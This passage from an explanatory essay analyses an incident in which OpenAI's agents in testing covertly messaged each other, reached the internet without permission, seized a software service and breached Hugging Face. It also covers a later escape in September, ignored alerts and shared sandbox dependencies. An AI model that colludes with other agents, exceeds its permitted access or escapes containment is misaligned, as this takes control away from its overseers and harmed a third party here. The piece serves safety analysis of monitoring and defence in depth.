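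Monitoring failed at more than one step. OpenAI's monitors for reading a model's reasoning were not running on these tests. But in late May an internal team had already noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the software service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. The response leaders did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

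Business Today reports in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* that OpenAI later replayed the agents' activity through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had studied the incident closely by then, so the replay was probably easier than detecting a new kind of attack. The replay also tested only detection, and in June people had received an alert but let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

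The breach also had the kind of shared causes that defeat redundancy. Sandboxes were meant to separate the agents from the internet and from each other, but both separations depended on the same software service. And because this was an internal test of what the models could do, several safeguards found in OpenAI's public products were missing at once.

The failures also formed a cascade. During training in May and June, agents had found ways to communicate through the service and use it to reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded unauthorized collaboration, and thinks this probably made the agents more likely to try it again in July. A leak in containment had therefore probably helped weaken alignment, and the resulting agents broke through containment again. Treating the two barriers as independent would miss this link.

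Nearly all the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That excluded the warnings of May and June.

Containment failed again in September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, Business Today reports. This time monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Defence in depth should work this way, but one success is weak evidence that the monitor is reliable, because even a monitor that fails half the time has a 50% chance of catching any one breach. Agents had escaped containment in May, July and September, so the risk depended heavily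 on how often the other barriers fail once containment has failed.

### Causes shared between companies

A common cause can also affect several developers. If they hire the same contractor to test their models, one mistake in its setup could let models from all of them escape. One possible link is Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the July breach. But separate incidents can still have a common cause. To look for one, an investigator would need to know who set up each test network and why it was open to the internet.

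A shared contractor can make the world more or less safe, depending on the top event. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 percent chance of a breakout in a given year. If the breakouts are independent, the chance of at least one is 41 percent, and the chance of all five is one in 100,000. If every breakout comes from the same contractor's mistakes and affects all five companies, both chances are 10 percent. The shared contractor therefore lowers the risk when one breakout is enough for a catastrophe, but raises it when the world relies on the other companies' models to help contain the one that escaped.
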